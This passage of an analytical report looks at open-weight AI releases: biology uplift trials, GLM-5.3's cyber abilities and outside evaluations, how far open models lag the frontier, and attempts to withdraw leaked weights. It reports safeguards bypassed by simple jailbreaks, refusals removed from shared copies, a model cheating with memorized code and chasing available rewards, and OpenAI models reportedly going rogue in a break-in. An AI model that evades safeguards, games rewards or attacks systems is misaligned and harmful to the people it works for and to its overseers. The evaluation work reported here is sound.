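People with models did better on four of the five single tasks, but every interval in the table includes zero. The strongest evidence for an effect comes from the cell-growing task, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was statistically significant (80% against 63%).

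Models also seemed to help people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet-only group completed the step. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

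### What a result of "no significant difference" can exclude

The main result was no significant difference between the groups, which people often read as "no difference". Four of the 77 people with models completed the central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The model group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and one more success in that group would have almost closed the gap.

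The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. Roughly, a true difference outside this range would fit the data poorly.

The researchers had designed the trial around a rise of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both rises are far above the upper limit, so the trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory in eight weeks.

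But the interval includes an increase of 6.9 points, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. The trial therefore can't rule out that models doubled the number of novices who succeed. The interval for the ratio of the two rates goes higher, to 2.6, because it also allows for uncertainty about the internet-only rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

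The estimates can also be used to calculate m, the share of the harm that is new, in the formula for the release decision. If a model multiplies the number of successes by R, then m is 1 − 1/R. The pooled estimate of 1.42 gives an m of about 0.30, and the upper limit of 2.62 gives about 0.62. At the lower limit, the model reduces the number of successes, so m is zero.

With the invented numbers used there, and no way to withdraw the weights, testing first was the better choice if m was above about 0.17. That corresponds to an R of only 1.2. So fairly small uplift could be enough to change the decision, and a trial of this size cannot distinguish small uplift from none. (This treats success at harmless laboratory tasks as a stand-in for harm, which is a big assumption.)

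These trials also don't measure the marginal risk of releasing a model, because they compare its users with a pre-AI baseline of people who have only the internet. That baseline suits the reply that the information is already public, but measuring marginal risk would take a third group that uses the best open-weight model already available. None of the trials described here included such a group.

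### The same generation of models on written tasks

Another trial from February 2026 had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some problems were about virology and laboratory troubleshooting, and others required programming. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial had much the same models, so the choice of models can't explain the different results.

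Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as making them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures instead of with all attempts. The effect is large by either measure, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, the value for no effect.

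On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and human experts scored 22.2%. The novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people did six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with and without models from one task to the next. This let each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, so they may have been better than most people at getting useful answers from them.

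Even with those reservations, the result is hard to reconcile with the reply that the data is already public. Both groups could use the internet, but the internet-only group's scores hardly improved as its members kept working. If the public text had been enough, more hours of searching should have helped.

On one problem set, a long virology design task, people without models scored higher than people with them, 58.2% to 53.4%, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper but had not given it to the models. They suspect that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. That would fit the filtering experiments, in which models trained without dangerous biology did well once they were given the relevant abstract. Much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the right document and picking out what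 matters in it. The evidence from this set is messy, because some models refused and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

### Why people did well on paper and badly in the laboratory

The usual explanation is hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. It is hard to learn from a written procedure what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contaminating them, and people normally learn this from someone working beside them. Some results of the laboratory trial fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

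But the results don't fit that explanation so well. Growing cells depends heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. Over 80% of each group failed to assemble DNA, and a large part of the difficulty in that task was intellectual, because participants had to analyze genetic sequences and order the right fragments and chemicals. The models frequently got these wrong. People with models placed their first orders sooner than people without, but they were no quicker to order the right things.

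A later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

This matters because the main measure required success at all three central tasks, so bad advice on one was enough to cancel any help with the other two. If newer models give good advice on assembling DNA, the same trial run today might have a noticeably different result. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have published such a trial, but it is a reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting fact about language models.

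Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience to stop people. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which deserves some weight, but the trial suggests that they shouldn't dismiss the barrier entirely. Given a stocked laboratory, harmless materials and eight weeks, about 94% of the novices still failed to complete the central tasks.

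Wrong answers also harm novices more than experts. An expert can often recognize a bad suggestion and ask a better question, while a novice may spend a week on it. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason scores on expert-written tests overstate how much a model helps beginners. They found that heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and that 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model.

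In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while people with models scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, on which people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Measured uplift therefore depends partly on how well people use models, which will probably improve with practice.

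### Determined attackers and unrestricted models

Trials measure how an average volunteer performs, but developers worry about the exceptional person who keeps going. Such people are rare, so small trials are likely to miss them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, suggests at least 100 people in the model group as a reasonable starting point for detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

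Real attackers can also work in teams, pay for help and take years. But they face problems that the volunteers didn't. The laboratory trial provided the building, equipment and materials, participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish, and nobody had to hide anything. These conditions probably made success more likely in both groups. The trial didn't test whether a model helps people acquire materials or avoid attention.

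People with real training have been studied much less. The main example is the biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial, who used GPT-4. A strong model might help trained biologists more than novices, because they have hands-on skill and can more easily spot bad advice, or it might help them less, because they need less help. Researchers would have to test this, but a trial in which experts practice the dangerous parts of biology raises its own problems. OpenAI kept its sample to 100 people partly to limit how many it exposed to dangerous information.

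For open weights, the most relevant trial would use a model with its refusals removed. In the laboratory trial, the safety filters were off and the tasks were harmless, so refusals probably mattered little. The computer-based trial used hosted models with safeguards, but 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. This suggests that removing the safeguards would not have raised scores in that trial by much, although people may not have mentioned every refusal.

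Trials are also slow compared with the pace of AI. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February, when its models were no longer the best available. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. Interpreting ambiguous results is among the hardest things for novices, so progress here could matter more than progress on factual questions. But a test without human participants can't show how much of that ability a beginner could use.

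### When an agent does the work

All these trials assume that a person does the task and a model gives advice. That assumption is already doubtful in cybersecurity, where there also seems to be no published randomized trial comparable to the biology ones. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one systems engineer with no hacking experience who used an AI framework on practice hacking challenges, and compares the results with those of competition teams. The study has no comparison group of similar novices using only the internet, so it can't separate the tool's contribution from the engineer's own ability.

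A large trial of novice hackers would be useful, but it might miss the main risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out attacks on simulated networks by itself. Starting such an attack takes little skill, so the model's ability on its own may be a better guide to the danger than how much it improves a novice's results. A trial's average could even understate the danger if most participants interfere with an agent that would have succeeded without them.

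Biology still requires someone to do laboratory work by hand, which limits how much AI models can help. Agents can do more of the planning and analysis, and RAND has published an initial assessment of whether they can choose and use biological tools (Barkan, Dev and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). Remote laboratories that carry out experiments to order could remove some of the hands-on work. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the spread of such laboratories could significantly change the risk, because attackers seemed to be held back more by a lack of physical access and expertise than by a lack of information.

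A developer who wants this kind of evidence before publishing weights would have to plan for a longer delay than developers are used to. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks for its final safety work, while the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and run the trial during that time, with refusals turned off for the participants. Even with the longer delay, a trial of 150 people might produce an interval too wide to decide the question.

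## What outside tests and real use showed after release

Few developers will wait months for a trial with volunteers. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, allowed two weeks for its last round of tests on GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would delay releasing the weights because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments.

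*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai then published the weights, and by the end of October two government bodies, a rival company and a security firm had reported their own tests of the model. Their results give some idea of what the delay achieved.

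### What the two weeks changed

Z.ai had done much of its testing before the two weeks began. It worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the testing found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including long-hidden bugs in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai published a count of more than 2,400 on the day it announced the model, so the delay can't have added many flaws to the total.

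It isn't clear how tightly Z.ai limited access. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and prices for the model when Z.ai had not yet released the weights. Paying customers may therefore have been using a hosted version during the delay. That would have been sensible, because Z.ai could still filter their requests and ban abusers.

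Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the weights.

Outside testers soon found that the refusal training often failed. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic published on 29 September, reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested the released weights on 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

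No outside group appears to have compared the August version with the one Z.ai released, so the refusals may have been even weaker before the two weeks. But stronger refusals would not have lasted long. By the end of September, people were sharing copies with the safeguards removed, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3…* (2026), a machine-written French summary of The Decoder's coverage.

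The delay may also not have covered every version of the model. When *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* came out, Z.ai had yet to release the full model's weights but had already released those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. If that order is right, Z.ai published a closely related model while the full one was still being tested. Le Fil IA reports that Anthropic got Flash to assemble a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

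The two weeks gave software makers some more time to fix the flaws that Z.ai's partners had reported, but security researchers usually give a vendor 90 days. Anthropic took much longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic offered it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

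On the published evidence, Z.ai's delay probably changed little about the model except its release date. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

### What outsiders measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

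Twelve days later, Anthropic's analysis put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. An attacker can run a model many times and needs only one attempt to work, though the successes probably cluster on the easier flaws.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The comparison of safeguards also favors Anthropic, since hosted models have protections that downloaded copies lack. According to Lawfare, a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration claimed that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic's chief executive says the company has never advocated a ban.

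Still, Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Testers who don't sell a rival model also got results consistent with theirs. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular's scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once. In those three, it used its access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that this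 was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had made some use of code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered version to see what changed. This would help much less with a flaw that nobody has discovered, because the original contains it too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorized code even when Irregular told it not to.

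Results also depend on whether testers use a model alone or through a provider's service. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 with and without the provider's filters, which is a direct way to measure how much protection is lost when someone downloads the weights. Government testers exclude the provider's service by running the weights themselves. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

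### An unchanged base with twice the score

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published on 16 June, and kept the same architecture. All the gains came from post-training.

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choosing.

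CAISI ran this test on GLM-5.2 in its July assessment. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score than CAISI's own report does. Z.ai's figures below come from its GLM-5.3 announcement.

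| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, for selected users | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hosted | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Testers set up the test differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large to be explained by differences in setup, and Japan's institute found a similar rise. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is just below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's count of browser exploits would also put GLM-5.3 just below Mythos Preview.

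Other tests show a smaller or less certain gain. On the Intelligence Index, a set of general tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the score rose from 53 to 60. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can trigger known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that in the CyberGym paper, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

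Z.ai got these gains by having the model practice on more tasks of more kinds. Its staff could not build enough practice environments, so AI agents built many of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. In some tasks, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company did not intend the jump in the model's ability to write exploits, which came from the model pursuing whatever rewards were available.

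Z.ai's results are a reason for caution about relying on tests like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Practice at hacking barely improved gpt-oss, so a reader could have concluded that further training adds little to a model's hacking ability. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled one score by further training an existing model, GLM-5.2. That model was stronger than gpt-oss to begin with, and Z.ai's training was broader. It covered long software engineering jobs as well as security, and gpt-oss had struggled with long tasks.

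A test of GLM-5.2 before its release in June could not have revealed this. CAISI's measurement was sound, but it described the model as Z.ai had trained it by then. Removing the model's refusals would not have changed the result much, because GLM-5.2 already attempted every exploit task CAISI gave it. A tester would have had to do something like Z.ai's next two months of development to find out what was possible.

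An ordinary attacker could not necessarily have done the same. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and training a model of that size with reinforcement learning takes a lot of hardware and expertise. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the data it used, and no outsider appears to have reproduced the gain from the GLM-5.2 weights. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT license, so a well-equipped company or government was free to try. Publishing GLM-5.2 therefore gave such groups a starting point for a much stronger hacking model, whatever Z.ai later decided about GLM-5.3.

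### Calculating how far open models trail

Hosted models give some warning of what future open models may be able to do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the institute reached its July estimate that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute calculates the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one, and subtracting the closed model's release date from the open model's. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, a lag of four months.

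The institute also tested models on its simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

In April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models had kept pace with closed models better on key benchmarks than as robust agents in varied situations. The longer lag on networks fits his observation. A lag measured on short tasks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they would be in a real attack.

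CAISI combines results from several tests into one scale before comparing models' release dates. The scale works like a chess rating, and every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 10% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 9), a model rated 400 points higher has about a 53% chance (odds of 10 to 9). By this method, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber skills and one from six months earlier overall.

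A lag in months doesn't measure how much weaker the open model is. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was four months behind on the short tasks. In those four months, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half of what Mythos Preview did. The estimate also applies only to the day an open model comes out, and the lag then grows by a month every month until a better open model arrives.

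The institute's method probably understates the abilities of open models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance. It also leaves out cost. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for its lower skill.

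The institute said in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April. The joint test of Kimi K3 that month was fairly reassuring on this point. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 also produced no full exploits on ExploitBench.

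*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took K3's result as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. But only three weeks after the K3 results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to the ability to build complete exploits that Mythos Preview had shown in April. The lag was between four and five months, counting to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and so fell within the institute's range. Expecting open models to follow Mythos Preview after the usual lag would have produced a better forecast than looking only at the best open model available at the time.

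Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. Irregular first saw a closed model make similar progress on its scenarios in December 2025, with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3 was announced. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, was about five months behind Mythos 5 on the UK institute's networks. Defenders who plan for the shorter estimates will lose little if the longer ones turn out to be right.

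The warning is useful only if defenders can act on it. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action about AI and cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit strong offensive skills to well-meaning users. If they are right, defenders have only the time between a hosted model's test results and an open model's release to prepare, and four months is short for an organization that still runs old software.

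### Why so few attacks have been traced

OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells hosted models, so his warning should be checked against what happened.

In October 2026, Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that investigators had traced few serious attacks to GLM-5.3. Lambert had not dismissed the danger beforehand. Lambert's April essay called an open model at the level of Mythos a more nuanced case than earlier alarms, because the worries about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical, especially in biology. So the October argument has some force, since anyone could download an open model at roughly the level people feared and no wave of attacks had visibly followed.

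Evidence from before GLM-5.3's release is mixed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' fears about GLM-5.2, but also one researcher's view that the AI-made malware seen in real attacks was still poor. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack came before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. The finding doesn't by itself show that open weights played a part, because an open-source agent is a program that can direct a hosted model.

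The late-October reports on GLM-5.3 from Irregular and Japan's institute add evidence about what the model can do in tests, but they don't identify any victims.

The lack of attacks traced to open models is weaker evidence that they aren't being misused than it would be for hosted models. Anthropic was able to document hackers using Claude, including in a large espionage campaign, because their requests went through its servers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes how attackers running a model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. No provider would have a record of such an attack. The best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking will therefore tend to involve hosted models, even if attackers come to prefer open ones.

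The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used. An investigator may recover the attacker's code and network logs, but several models could have written the same code, and so could a person. Attackers can also use one model to find a way in and another to write the tools, or use a fine-tuned copy that no longer writes like the original. Unless investigators seize a machine that holds the attacker's prompts or model files, they may have no way to connect the attack to a particular set of weights.

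Lambert's observation is decent evidence against a large number of serious attacks using GLM-5.3, but it can't rule out a few. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a 5% chance of tracing any serious attack to the model behind it. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 in ten such attacks, there would be a 60% chance that investigators had traced none of them. With 100 attacks, that chance would be less than 1%. Lambert also made the observation only a month or two after the weights were due, and an intruder can stay in a network undetected for longer than that.

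Saxe sees GLM-5.2 as an emergency but accepts that the worst has not happened. An interview in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* covers why the predicted disasters have not happened and why AI has so far favored defenders. Saxe's two views are compatible because criminals need time to reorganize around a new tool, and many of them already make money with older methods. Saxe also thinks that most of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck that a model could remove, so AI would have to help with several tasks at once to transform it.

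### Defenders who needed a downloaded model

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model is still Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hosted models had refused to help with the investigation. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack as well as analyze it.

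CAISI's tests suggest why GLM-5.2 was willing to do this work. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI sent it, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad intent. Investigators need this tolerance when they paste in an attacker's commands and ask what they do, but it helps attackers just as much if they leave out their malicious purpose.

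Hosted providers can also help defenders by letting organizations register to use the models most capable of security work, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This could suit a security team that plans ahead, but a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to apply and may not want to send its logs to an outside provider. In Hugging Face's case, the provider's own models had carried out the attack.

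The larger defensive totals are good evidence that defenders benefit from capable models, but they are weaker evidence about open weights because both came from restricted access. Z.ai's partners found their 2,436 flaws before the company published GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with a model whose weights Anthropic has never released. Z.ai could also have offered OpenVuln, its service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for flaws, without publishing the weights.

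## Attempts to withdraw published models

Z.ai could delay GLM-5.3 because it still controlled the weights. Other developers have tried to withdraw a model after outsiders had copies. In each case below, people could still get the model, though sometimes with more effort.

### LLaMA, leaked in March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial license. The largest had 65 billion weights. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all the models on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

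On 20 March 2023, an agent for Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the company's LLaMA models (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). The agent said that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed Meta's copyright, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This had no effect on the BitTorrent copies of the models, which didn't depend on GitHub.

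Takedown notices can also fail on legal grounds. A user can contest a removal under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, and GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. One GitHub user proposed a counterclaim against Meta on the basis that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. If courts accepted this argument, developers would lose their main tool for removing leaked weights from websites.

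In June, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked what the company had done to track copies and how many researchers it had approved. They also acknowledged that access to a full model allows testing that closed systems make difficult.

Meta had already said that the leak would not end its open research, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, which left little reason to keep trying to take down copies of the older model.

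### WizardLM-2, published before its safety test

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published the weights of two language models, WizardLM-2 8x22B and the much smaller WizardLM-2 7B. The group had made the larger model, which has 141 billion weights, by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral had released the week before. The WizardLM group's announcement, *Introducing WizardLM-2!*, called the larger model the best open-source language model in internal tests on highly complex tasks.

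Within hours, the weights were gone from the official page. The group, WizardLM, apologized on Hugging Face, explaining that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces material such as insults, threats and sexually explicit text. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the model again. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report by The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication.

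A few hours was plenty of time to copy the model. At two bytes per weight, the larger version is about 282 gigabytes and can be downloaded over a one-gigabit connection in under 40 minutes. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had saved the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment.

Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta. Meta had not given anyone permission to redistribute LLaMA, but Microsoft's researchers had published WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone copy, change and sell the work. The license is irrevocable, so deleting the official page did not make the other copies illegal.

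OctoAI, a company that hosted open-weight models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online almost immediately and kept it there. The same week, it had another company, Vijil, test the model for toxicity. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes 9,900 prompts in nine categories, chosen to provoke bad answers, with a separate model judging the replies. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3% on average, compared with 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was built from. WizardLM-2's lowest score was 96%, on a set of 50 adversarial attacks, two of which it failed.

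OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome this result, and Microsoft's own test may have been stricter. Still, the result suggests that WizardLM-2 added little risk of this kind, because people could already download the more toxic Mixtral model. None of the nine categories measured other kinds of risk, such as whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons.

The missed test would probably have taken Microsoft very little time, since OctoAI and Vijil had results within days. Even if those results had been alarming, Microsoft could have done nothing more about the existing copies. The group had also announced that it would publish a third model, with 70 billion weights, in the following days. It doesn't appear to have done so, so Microsoft apparently stopped in time to prevent that model's release.

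A year after the apology, the group's Hugging Face page still had no re-release. Its older models had also disappeared, and on 26 April 2024 a user started a public list of copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024). The user asked anyone with the files on a hard disk to upload them, but warned that no check had been made of whether the copies matched the originals. When an official page is deleted, users who still want the model have to trust a stranger's version. Some older file formats for weights can also run hidden code when someone opens them.

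The copies remained available. The one alpindale uploaded, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was downloaded 9,808 times in one month in the summer of 2026. In October 2026, customers could still rent the model for $0.62 per million tokens through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, whose page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) lists it under Microsoft's name.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed after almost two years

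Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take the model down in a dispute over intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that the platform flagged the page while it waited for a formal request. Stability AI later dropped the matter, and the model stayed up.

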